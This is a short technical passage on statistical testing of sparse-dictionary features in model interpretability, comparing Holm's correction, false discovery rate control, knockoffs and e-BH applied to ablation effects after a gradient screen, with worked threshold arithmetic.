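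For a few named features, Holm's correction with matched controls and an ablation test is the better choice, because the false discovery rate describes a whole list rather than any one feature on it. In a list of 129 features where 10% are expected to be false positives, the features that barely passed are probably more likely to be false positives than the ones at the top.

When a researcher screens thousands of features, a list with a few errors is usually good enough, because it is used to decide what to examine next. Knockoffs are suitable for finding which features carry information about a label, once someone has checked them on sparse activations. To find which features the model uses, a researcher can rank the whole dictionary by gradient, keep the top few hundred, and run e-BH on their ablation effects, measured on new prompts.

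The shorter list also lowers the threshold. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, a single discovery at a 5% target rate needs an e-value of 491,520. If a gradient screen reduces the dictionary to 500 candidates and 50 of them have real effects of similar size, each needs an e-value of only 200.
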